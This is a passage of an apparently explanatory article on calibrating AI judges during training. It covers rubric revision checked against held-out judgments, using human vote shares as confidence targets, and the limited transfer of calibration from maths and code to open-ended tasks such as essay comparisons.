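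Fan and Yoon's method also revises the rubric during training. After each stage, it uses the policy's answers to find vague requirements and proposes clearer wording. It accepts a revision only if the judge then agrees more closely with reference judgments on held-out cases and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed. Without these conditions, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does. The full method also requires evidence for each point of credit. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, it raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points over training with an unchanging judge.

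A developer could apply the same rule to preference judgments in a self-judging loop. They would collect several human votes on each of a few hundred pairs and accept a new judge or rubric only if its confidence stayed close to the vote shares. A panel of models would be cheaper than human voters. Requiring three models to agree removes many of their individual errors, but it wouldn't have caught the bias that nearly all the models showed in TASTE.

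### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Human votes are expensive, so developers would like a judge to learn calibration on maths and code and then apply it to everything else. Moonshot relies on this transfer when it trains Kimi K2's critic on checkable tasks, but there is limited evidence that it works.

Accuracy on questions with checkable answers may not transfer to questions without them. In the study by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 87% of the checkable JudgeBench pairs, but it matched only 41% of the labels in TASTE. Disagreement among the experts accounts for some of that difference, but other researchers achieved 77%.

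Calibration transfers only partly, even between tasks that have answer keys. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a Brier reward, and it was much less well calibrated on new datasets than on its training task. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction on maths that helped one judge in other fields but made another worse.

A judge that learned its confidence on maths may also be overconfident on open-ended tasks. Suppose it has learned that the verdicts it reaches by careful reasoning are right 95% of the time, and it then compares pairs of essays where 70% of readers prefer the same one. Even if it always picks the readers' favourite, any given reader will agree with it only 70% of the time, so its 95% confidence is 25 points too high. More reasoning can often resolve doubt about a maths problem, so the judge has had little practice with pairs where the right confidence stays at 70%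 however long it reasons. It would need some human votes to learn to report 70% on such pairs.
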